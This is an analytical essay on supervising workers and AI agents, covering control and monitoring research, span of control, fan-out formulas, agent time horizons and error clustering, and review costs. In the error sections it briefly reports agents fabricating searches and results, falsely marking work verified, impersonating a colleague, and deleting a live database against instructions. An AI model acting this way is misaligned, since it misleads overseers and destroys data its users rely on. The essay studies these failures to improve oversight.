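Close control can reduce effort even when workers, unlike the operators, have nothing to hide. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) showed this with a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal, at the agent's own expense. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum.

Most agents did less when the principal required a minimum. A purely selfish agent would have done more, because they would do nothing without one. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust. Falk and Kosfeld's *Distrust* (2004), an earlier version of the study, reports that most principals trusted the agent and set no minimum.

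The overall effect on principals depended on how high the minimum was. A low minimum can leave them worse off than either a high one or none, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that, with no minimum, seven out of ten agents would give 30 points each and the other three would give nothing, for a total of 210. If the principals require at least 5 points, the three give 5 each, but the seven feel distrusted and give only 15 each, so the total falls to 120. If the minimum is 25, all ten have to give at least that much, so the total is at least 250.

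Each principal in the game chose whether to control the agent, so the agent could easily take the decision personally. Clerks may not take a rule personally if it applies to all of them from the first day. The game is much more like a supervisor suddenly asking one experienced clerk to account for every hour.

### Electronic monitoring across many studies

Software now lets employers watch their staff all day at little cost. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of earlier studies and found no evidence that such monitoring improves performance, but found that every form of it increased stress. An earlier version of the same work, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), reports that workers had better attitudes when organisations monitored them more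 openly and less invasively. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) also found no overall link between monitoring and performance, but monitored workers had slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction.

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions. Hand washing rose sharply under electronic monitoring, at least at first. *The Invisible Eye* found that call-centre employees handled calls better when assessments were closer together. The researchers did not assign the timing at random, so the assessments may not have caused the improvement. But assessing a call, unlike counting keystrokes, gives a supervisor something specific to correct.

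The two meta-analyses are mostly about whether to monitor people electronically at all, so they offer little help to someone who already listens to calls and is deciding whether to do it weekly or monthly.

### How close, and for how long

The nurses improved under a coach who watched them for two minutes at a time, while the phone operators slowed down when their managers watched. The nurses were there to learn and had no better method to hide. The operators already knew how to do the work, often by better methods than the written instructions gave, and the managers were checking whether they followed those instructions. Close observation is therefore less risky when it is meant to teach than when it is meant to check compliance, and it helps if workers know which purpose it serves.

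When a check is meant to hold people accountable, how closely to watch them depends on whether the result shows how they did the work. The factory could test a finished phone within minutes, so it had little need to police the stickers. An infection may appear days later, with no way to trace it to one nurse's hands, so a hospital has to check hand washing directly. It also has to keep checking, because caregivers who know what to do may still stop doing it.

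Close checks can lead workers to hide the errors the checks are meant to find. Managers at the phone factory saw tidy desks, full pairs of gloves and perfect hourly totals. At the supermarkets, store managers with a bonus kept quiet about their problems. Figures that workers have arranged for a visitor are also a poor basis for setting pay. A supervisor will learn more by asking people to demonstrate their shortcuts and promising that nobody will get into trouble for it.

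The lift-repair firm could apply all of this to a single mechanic. He rarely has to free a trapped passenger, so he should practise it every month or two with someone who can correct him. (An AI agent would not get out of practice between jobs.) He tests safety brakes every week and knows how to do it. But nobody would notice a skipped test until the brake was needed, so the firm should retest a few of his lifts at random for as long as he works there. The firm can let him choose the order in which he does a routine service, provided the lift runs properly afterwards.

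If the firm later wants to drop one of these checks, it can first drop it for a few mechanics and keep measuring their work, as the hospitals kept the dispenser counters running. Mechanics who have learned a lasting habit should do as well as before. If their work gets worse, the firm can bring the check back for them and keep it for everyone else.

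## How many workers one supervisor can look after

A supervisor at the lift-repair firm who coaches and checks one mechanic could probably do the same for four more, but not for twenty. How many he can manage depends on how often each mechanic needs him and for how long. The same is true of someone who runs several AI agents at once.

### Graicunas's count of relationships

In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to show mathematically that a supervisor should have few subordinates. His paper reappeared in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937). He argued that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only the people who report to them. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he also has to think about how each behaves when the other is present, and what they think of each other.

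For n subordinates, Graicunas counted three kinds of relationship:

- n between the supervisor and each subordinate alone
- n(n − 1) between subordinates, with Dick's view of Harry separate from Harry's view of Dick
- n(2^(n−1) − 1) between the supervisor and groups of two or more, counting each group once for every member

Added together, these come to:

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

The number of relationships is 6 for two subordinates, 44 for four, 100 for five and 24,708 for twelve. Adding a fifth subordinate makes the team a quarter larger but more than doubles the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that, except in routine work, a supervisor should have at most five subordinates and probably only four.

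The arithmetic is right, but it counts possible contacts, not the work a supervisor has to do. A supervisor of twelve would need about 412 hours a week to give each relationship one minute. Supervisors of twelve manage because most of the possible groups never meet. The total also depends on how relationships are counted. When Graicunas counted each pair and each group only once, he got 41 for five subordinates and 4,161 for twelve.

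The limit of four or five subordinates comes from an assumption, not from Graicunas's formula. He assumed that a supervisor could keep track of at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups, which are exactly the numbers the formula gives for a team of four.

His exceptions have held up better than his limit. He accepted that a supervisor can have more subordinates if their work rarely brings them into contact. In the First World War, the general commanding a British infantry division had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. By the same reasoning, one supervisor might look after twelve mechanics who each service their own buildings more easily than six engineers designing one installation together.

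### Small teams at the airport

Airlines provide some evidence that smaller teams can do better. Jody Hoffer Gittell's *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001) used surveys and company records from several sites to study how staff get a plane ready to leave. Where each supervisor had fewer front-line workers, service was better, planes left the gate sooner after landing, and employees were more productive. Gittell had expected the best-coordinated airlines to need fewer supervisors, and many scholars then believed that companies should remove supervisors to give workers more freedom.

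Gittell's *Engaging Co-workers in Relational Leadership* later described how supervisors spent their time at two of the airlines. American Airlines had cut supervisors until each oversaw an average of 33.8 airport workers. The supervisors had little time to watch the work or coach anyone, and one said, "We only have time to focus on the bad apples." After a delay, they looked for a group to blame because headquarters required them to report one.

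Southwest Airlines had one supervisor for every 8.7 workers. Supervisors loaded bags when a crew was short-handed, and after a delay they asked the workers what had happened and how to avoid it next time. One station manager said that if supervisors shouted at people, "we won't know why it was late."

Besides having smaller teams, Southwest expected its supervisors to help, while American expected them to assign blame. If American had hired more supervisors and changed nothing else, the only result might have been faster blame. But a Southwest supervisor could not have worked alongside 34 people often enough to know their jobs, so a small team was probably necessary for that kind of supervision, even if not sufficient.

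Gittell thinks small teams help most when workers depend on each other, as gate agents and baggage handlers do. Graicunas thought so too, but his reason was that all the relationships would overwhelm the supervisor. In the research Gittell reviews, supervisors of interdependent work did not spend significantly more time coordinating it, because the workers coordinated more among themselves. A supervisor who knows the workers well can help them agree on goals and understand their results, which are hard to judge when each person does only one part of the work.

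### Why the average team is larger than most teams

In the United States, the average number of people reporting to a manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, according to Harter's Gallup article *Span of Control*. The 2025 average is nearly 50% higher than in 2013, but the median has stayed at five or six.

A few very large teams can produce this gap. Suppose nine managers have 6 people each and a tenth has 66. The average is 12 people per manager, but nine of the ten managers have half that many, and more than half of the 120 workers are in the team of 66.

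| People reporting to the manager | Share of US managers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 37% |
| Fewer than 10 (including those above) | 66% |
| 10 to 24 | 22% |
| 25 or more | 13% |

Harter attributes most of the latest rise to teams of 25 or more, whose share grew by two percentage points in a year. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The megamanager era* that Meta's applied AI engineering division has 50 employees for each manager. The article also reports that companies are using AI both to take over managers' paperwork and to justify having fewer managers.

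Large teams can do well. Gallup compared more than 92,000 teams and found that in those with fewer than 20 people, more engaged teams were more productive and lost fewer workers. In larger teams, this link held in some industries and varied widely in others. Gallup also found that about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with one in four of the rest.

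Harter concludes that regular communication matters more than team size. The survey is weak evidence for that, because people who already like their jobs may be more likely to call a conversation meaningful. Gallup also sells tools for coaching managers, so it may benefit financially from this conclusion. Even if feedback works equally well in a large team, the 15 to 30 minutes of conversation Harter suggests having with each person every week would take a manager of 25 people up to 12.5 hours a week.

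In Gallup's survey, 97% of managers did work of their own in addition to managing, and it took up a median of 40% of their time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 24 hours for supervision, which is four hours per person in a team of six and less than one hour per person in a team of 25.

Supervisors can cope with a larger team by talking to people in groups. *Span of control and span of activity* found that chief executives with more direct reports spent more time with subordinates and in large meetings, and less time on unplanned activities. A supervisor can quickly announce a new rule about quotations in a large meeting, but is unlikely to find out there that one clerk has misread a delivery term.

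IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?* concludes that there is no universal rule for the number of workers per supervisor, because firms with very different structures survive. A supervisor can still estimate the right number for a particular job.

### How often workers ask, and how long an answer takes

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained why firms have layers of supervisors. In his model, workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to a specialist. This saves the firm from teaching everyone everything, but the specialist has to spend time on each problem they pass up.

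The number of workers one specialist can support depends on how often they ask and how long an answer takes. If each worker asks q questions an hour and each takes h hours to answer, a specialist who does nothing else can support:

1/(qh)

Suppose each purchasing clerk handles three orders an hour and asks the supervisor about one order in fifteen, which is one question every five hours. If each answer takes fifteen minutes, each clerk uses an average of three minutes of the supervisor's time per hour, so the supervisor could support twenty clerks. If better training halved the number of questions, the supervisor could support forty.

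Training takes time too, so it makes sense to teach only what comes up often. If the supervisor needs two hours to teach a clerk an unusual customs form and fifteen minutes to answer a question about it, teaching saves him time only if that clerk would otherwise ask more than eight times. Answering questions faster lets the supervisor support more clerks, but it also makes training each one less worthwhile, so the clerks may ask more often.

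A supervisor who spends 40% of his time on his own work could support only twelve of these clerks instead of twenty. He also has to look for mistakes that nobody asks about. The new clerk who misread "ex works" never passed the problem up, because she did not know she had one. If he spends fifteen minutes a day checking each clerk's orders, the number he can support falls again:

| What the supervisor does | Time per clerk per day | Time available per day | Clerks |
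|---|---|---|---|
| Only answers questions | 24 minutes | 480 minutes | 20 |
| Answers questions and does his own work | 24 minutes | 288 minutes | 12 |
| Also checks each clerk's orders | 39 minutes | 288 minutes | 7 |

A firm that sets team size by how many questions clerks ask will therefore make its teams too large, especially if many of the clerks are new. New clerks ask more questions and also make more of the mistakes they don't ask about.

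### Fan-out: how many machines one person can run

Researchers who study robots use a similar calculation for the number of machines one person can keep working without neglecting any, which they call *fan-out*. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work usefully on its own. *Interaction time* is how long the person must then spend on it before it can continue. The formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

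Suppose an AI agent can work for 40 minutes and then needs 8 minutes of attention. While it works, the operator has time to attend to five others, so he can run six in all. Garicano's reasoning gives the same answer, because each agent needs 8 minutes of attention in every 48, and 48/8 is 6.

Neglect time should mean how long the operator can safely leave the agent alone, which may be much less than how long it can run without stopping. An agent that misreads a price list might keep working for a day, but if the formula for the interval between checks gives two hours, its neglect time is two hours.

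The basic formula also assumes that the agents take turns perfectly. In practice, two may need the operator at once, or one may finish while he is reading something else and sit idle until he notices. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people controlling several uncrewed aircraft, added this waiting time to the formula in 2008:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits 12 minutes for attention, the result falls from 6 to 3. But the waiting time itself depends on how many agents there are. A standard model of queues can estimate it, if the times vary randomly around averages of 40 and 8 minutes and the operator deals with agents in the order in which they stop:

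| Agents | Average wait each time | Agents working at any moment | Operator's time spent on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 minutes | 2.4 | 47% |
| 4 | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.9 minutes | 3.6 | 72% |
| 6 | 11.4 minutes | 4.0 | 81% |

With six agents, the average wait is 11.4 minutes, and the formula gives a fan-out of only about 3. With three agents, the waits are short, and the formula gives 4.6. The fan-out matches the number of agents at four, so four is a more realistic answer than six.

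An operator can supervise more than four agents. Six get more done than four, because on average 4.0 of them are working instead of 3.0. If an idle agent costs almost nothing, the operator may be happy to let some wait. But the two extra agents together add only as much work as one agent that never stops, and answering all six takes four fifths of the operator's day. That leaves little time for his own work, or for an agent that turns out to need an hour instead of eight minutes.

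The same queues form when workers need a supervisor. A supervisor with twenty clerks and no other duties would have just enough time to answer their questions, but only if no two clerks asked at the same time. Otherwise clerks would wait, and some would probably guess instead of asking.

### Developers running several coding agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how many coding agents software developers run at once, and whether a better display lets them run more. They first interviewed 14 experienced users at a research organisation. Eight usually ran three agents at a time, and most ran between two and four. Each person's maximum was generally between three and eight, although one had given small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

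Developers started extra agents mainly to avoid waiting for the first one. One who ran five or six said he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. All 14 developers found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer, and one had forgotten what he told the first agent to do by the time he got back to it.

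Most of them tried to keep the agents' work separate, like the general's three brigades. Eleven split up the code or the tasks so that agents would not change each other's work. One developer who had let the agents' work overlap found that sorting out the differences took longer than doing the jobs one after another. The fan-out formula leaves out this extra time because it treats every agent as independent.

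Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a web application that developers use alongside their usual coding tools. Before the work starts, it analyses the tasks and proposes which can run at the same time. It then records what each agent does and shows all the agents on one screen, where an agent's card blinks when that agent needs an answer.

Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. The researchers varied the order and which tool was used for which project. Each project had six tasks, including two that changed the same file and two that had to be done in order.

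| Average per developer, unless stated | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
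| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

With ParallelPilot, developers ran about one more agent at their busiest moment and finished tasks 63% faster. Speed rose by more than the number of agents, which suggests that better planning and shorter waits also helped. The experiment cannot separate these effects because developers got the plan, the records and the screen together. When asked how many agents they would be comfortable supervising in future, developers said 4.0 with ParallelPilot and 2.6 without it.

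The improvements in the last two rows were too small to distinguish from chance. Developers were much better at knowing when an agent needed them, but not at knowing what to do about it. Some thought they understood the work less well because they no longer had to piece together what each agent had done. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the work closely. Another preferred to work without ParallelPilot, partly because they were "scared of giving up control."

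ParallelPilot alerts the developer when an agent finishes, asks a question, reports an error or gets stuck. An agent that has misunderstood its task, but hasn't detected the mistake and is working steadily, triggers no alert until it finishes. It may then report success.

The experiment also left out much of what normally takes a developer's time. The tasks were short, and nobody had to review the code or combine the agents' changes. Long and colleagues checked that finished tasks matched real changes in the code, but did not measure how well developers had checked the work. Three agents at once may therefore be too many for a developer who is responsible for the result.

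An operator who uses the fan-out formula should count reviewing as part of interaction time. If he spends 8 minutes answering an agent's questions after each 40-minute run and another 12 reading its output, the basic formula gives three agents instead of six. The time agents spend waiting for him would reduce the number further.

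## How errors start and grow in long-running AI agents

How often to check an AI agent and how many agents one operator can run depend on how long an agent works before it makes a serious mistake. A supervisor can learn this about a clerk from months of the clerk's orders, but for agents the main public evidence comes from tests on tasks of different lengths and from logs of failed runs.

### An agent's half-life

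METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gives agents software tasks that people have also attempted, and records how long the people took. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results fit fairly well with a simple model in which the agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work that the task contains.

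If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is:

2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A constant error rate λ leaves a chance of e^(−λt) that nothing has gone wrong by time t. This equals one half when t = h, so:

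λ = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69/h

Operators usually want a success rate above 50%. Under this rule, the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks about a third as long as h, 90% of tasks a seventh as long, and 99% of tasks a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the METR data that Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter rather than the third the rule predicts, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

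Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps, and that agents must get every step right because they seldom recover from a bad one. People's success fell more slowly than the rule predicts. About half finished 90-minute tasks, so only 6% should have finished 12-hour tasks, but more than 20% did. People may have been better than agents at repairing their mistakes, or the figures may mix people of very different ability.

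### Human hours and running hours

METR's estimates for recent models are rough. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks to test the model on. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

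METR added much longer tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

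Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours. Its error rate is then 0.017 per hour of human work, or about one failure every 58 of those hours. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works five times as fast finishes a 40-hour task in eight hours, so its error rate per running hour is five times as high, at 0.087. With the costs of the catalogue agent described earlier, the interval formula gives 5.4 running hours between checks. An operator who mistakenly used the rate per human hour would wait 12 hours.

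ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because the interval depends on the square root of the horizon, an error that large would change it from 5.4 hours to as little as 3.5 or as much as 8.1. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an operator who always switches to the newest model could lengthen the interval by about 40% with each doubling.

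To use these figures, the operator also has to estimate how long the agent's task would take a person. METR's timings come from skilled people who were new to the project, so the right comparison is a competent contractor in their first week, who may take far longer than an employee who does the job every month. Separate jobs don't add up to one long task. If an agent has to enter 100 price lists that would each take a person half an hour, METR would count 100 half-hour tasks, because a mistake in one list need not spoil the others.

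Software can check the results of most of METR's tasks. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. In the November update, AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. An error rate taken from a time horizon is therefore probably too low for work that needs judgment.

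### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord withdrew his claim that agents fail at a constant rate, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton fitted a curve with one more parameter, k. The curve gives the chance of success as 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h is the half-life. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as in the old rule, and falls as a task goes on if k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model and usually close to 0.6, while for people it was about 0.37.

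A lower k makes an agent better than the half-life rule predicts on tasks longer than h, but worse on shorter ones, which are the ones an operator can safely delegate. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two rules give these limits:

| Success rate wanted | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
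| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The agent would get about one of the 100 price lists wrong under the first rule and about five under the second. A third curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon 20 times further out. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task can be if an agent has to succeed 99% of the time. An operator with many short jobs would do better to check a few dozen of them carefully and count the errors.

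The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

Even if k is below 1, the curves cannot show that an agent becomes safer the longer it works on a task, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A k below 1 is therefore not a reason to check the agent less often towards the end. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Among one-hour tasks, 27% fail. As tasks get longer, nearly all the hard ones fail, so the remaining successes are nearly all easy ones. Between four and eight hours, the failure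 rate therefore appears to be only about 6% an hour, although no task became safer as it went on.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks close to that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao then used METR's repeated attempts at the same tasks to distinguish between the two explanations. They gave no evidence that the risk falls during a task, and suggested that it rises for several leading models. But this conclusion assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task.

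To test that assumption, Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96 than when it ended at 48. Longer lists of numbers in the instructions explained most of the difference for the first model and about half for the second.

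When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct answer to step 24, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the result suggests that a check may prevent later errors as well as catch existing ones, if the operator confirms the work so far and restarts the agent from there with only the material it still needs.

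### Errors that start early and show late

A time horizon gives the chance that a task fails, but not when the fatal error happened. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems, mostly on questions that required research. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure and the step at which the failure became visible.

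In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could compare when the error occurred with when the failure showed, the median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure showed was 67% of the run. In a ten-hour run with those proportions, the agent would go wrong after about 1.8 hours, and nobody would see a bad result until about 8.5 hours in. They cite a larger study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (2026), which also found that the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

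The most common kind of error, in 42% of runs, was a bad decision by an agent that had the information to make a good one. In another 26%, an agent made something up, for instance by reporting a search it had never done. In 11%, it misread or ignored a result.

In one run from a different set of tests, an early error used up all the remaining time. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. Anyone who had read the log after the first few minutes could have corrected the error.

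In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure showed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68. In 41, an agent had the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together, these two groups make up 88% of the 68. In one of these runs, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified.

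An agent or tool raised an alarm in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief and got stuck in the same way. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error came from something like the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it. An operator who notices an error therefore needs to find and correct the belief or instruction behind it before restarting the agent.

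These figures have several weaknesses. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and no human annotated the same runs by the same rules. Humans had labeled the step that decided the failure in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs. Where the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, partly because it was told to find the earliest relevant error.

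The study also covers only runs that failed. Agents in successful runs may make just as many early errors and fix them, so the 88% does not mean that agents ignore contrary evidence 88% of the time. Errors can also lengthen a run, because a stuck agent keeps taking steps, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the run. Most of the runs were short, with a median of 9 steps for one system and 33 for the other. Of the longer runs, which are closer to the work of a long-running agent, 90% contained contrary evidence.

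Even so, the early median deserves some weight. If errors came at a steady rate, agents would have to average nearly four errors per run for half of the first errors to fall in the first 18% of a run. Either these agents made many errors, or they were more likely to make one at the beginning of a run, when they interpret the task and choose a plan. In both cases, it is worth checking the plan and the agent's factual assumptions early.

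### How one error leads to another

An uncorrected error can do more damage over time because the agent builds on it or because it makes new errors more likely. Wang and colleagues saw agents build on errors in 74 of their 95 runs, keeping a false belief and using it again. They do not report how fast the damage grew in hours or money, and in 92 runs no agent changed anything outside its own workspace. The operator therefore has to estimate the growth rate in the formula for compounding damage from their own knowledge of the work, such as how many later entries depend on each price.

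An error makes later errors more likely because a language model chooses each step by reading a text that includes its own earlier steps. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Sinha and colleagues put wrong earlier steps into that text. The models, including larger ones, became less accurate on later steps. Versions that could "think", meaning write out their reasoning before answering, did not have this problem.

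Many agents now use models that reason this way, so this effect may matter less than it did. But both of Zhao's models reasoned before answering and still did worse on the same steps in longer tasks. Reasoning may also do little to correct a wrong price that the agent saved in a file hours ago and has no reason to doubt.

An agent running a business has many chances to build on its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that every model had runs that went off course in *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops, although each decision was simple. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so such failures may be much rarer now.

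Errors can also pass from one agent to another. Yan and colleagues cite a study of six systems in which a single planted error spread through the agents' messages and led them to agree on something false. In another study they cite, false claims faded as agents passed them on, but so did some of the true information. So an operator can't count on agents that read each other's work to correct it.

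### Checking sooner after an error

If errors make further errors more likely, they should come in clusters. Yan and colleagues tested whether knowing about an agent's recent errors helps to predict the next one. They used a *Hawkes process*, a model that seismologists use for aftershocks, in which each event raises the rate of further events for a while. In a simple version, the error rate s hours after a single error is:

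μ + α × 2^(−s/b)

Here μ (mu) is the usual rate, α (alpha) is how much an error adds to it, and b is the time the extra risk takes to halve. The extra risks from several errors add up.

Suppose the catalogue agent usually makes 0.05 errors an hour, each error raises that rate by 0.15, and the increase halves every two hours. Just after an error, the rate is four times the usual one, and six hours later it is still about 40% higher than usual. If nothing else goes wrong, the rule for error rates that change over time puts the next check after about 4.5 hours instead of 7.1. Each error directly causes another 0.43 on average, and those cause further errors, so in the long run the agent makes about 76% more errors than it would at its usual rate.

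Those numbers are invented, but Yan and colleagues found this clustering in both sets of records they examined. The first set had 163 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, where developers share code. The researchers fitted their model to some of the sessions and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. The second set had 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting goals, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. In both sets, a model that took recent errors into account predicted later ones better than an otherwise identical model that ignored them, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

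Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They tried other versions of the model before choosing this one, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional. The results do not show how much an operator should shorten the interval.

They also don't show why errors cluster. An early error may cause the later ones, or the agent may be making separate mistakes because it has reached a difficult part of the job. An operator should check sooner in either case, but the right response depends on the cause. If one misread price caused the other errors, correcting it and everything the agent built on it should bring the error rate back down. If the supplier's price list is confusing, the agent will keep misreading it, so the operator should keep checking closely until the agent has finished that list.

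Small mistakes can be useful warnings. In one GitHub session, an agent tried to open a file in the wrong place although an earlier search had shown where it was. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already looked at the code containing that step. The first mistake did no harm, but it showed that the agent was losing track of what it had read. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent made up data and test results before it deleted a customer's live database against instructions. In Anthropic's month-long trial of a model running a small shop, the model made up a conversation and then several related things.

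Checks that depend on a warning cannot replace regular ones. Yan and colleagues assume in their model that the supervisor sees each error promptly, and they point out that errors can pile up otherwise. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, most errors stayed hidden for much of the run, and more than two thirds of the runs gave no clear warning. An operator who waited for a warning would therefore have missed most of those failures until the end. Regular checks find the first error, and the operator can then move the next check forward based on what they found.

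## What it costs people to review AI agents, and what they miss

Regular checks catch an agent's errors only if the operator has time to review the work and can see what is wrong with it. Companies that use agents heavily have begun to publish figures on how much time review takes. There is less evidence about what reviewers miss, and some of it is much older than AI agents.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

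*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) is a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of its own workforce. It found that by August, agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. The count covers only sessions in which an employee directs the agent, so it leaves out agents that run entirely on their own.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) added up how long agent sessions ran, left out any wait of more than 30 minutes, and compared the total with a 40-hour week for each employee. Shorter waits therefore seem to count as agent hours, so six hours of sessions may include much less than six hours of work.

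In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to give an instruction, confirm a result or decide what to do next, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study. This presumably includes time when an agent had finished its job and its user was at lunch. If the 80% applies to the same sessions as the six hours, agents were working for between 1.2 and 6 hours per employee hour, depending on how many of the waits were short.

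Some press coverage reports this figure inconsistently. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives it as 80% of elapsed session time, but the article's one-line summary gives it as 80% of delays. The summary's version would be a much weaker finding, since delays might have been only a small part of each session.

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much agents produce. But an idle agent is not necessarily a loss, and Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

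Reading is a bigger problem. The researchers estimated how long an employee would need to read everything that their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of departments:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
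| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

In finance, reading one week of agent output would take longer than the 31 hours a year that Deloitte's old appraisal system took per employee. In engineering, it would take more than the 168 hours in a week.

These estimates of reviewing time could be too low, because people can read a friendly email at 250 words a minute but need longer to check a contract or code. They could also be too high, because nobody needs to read every line an agent writes about which files it opened.

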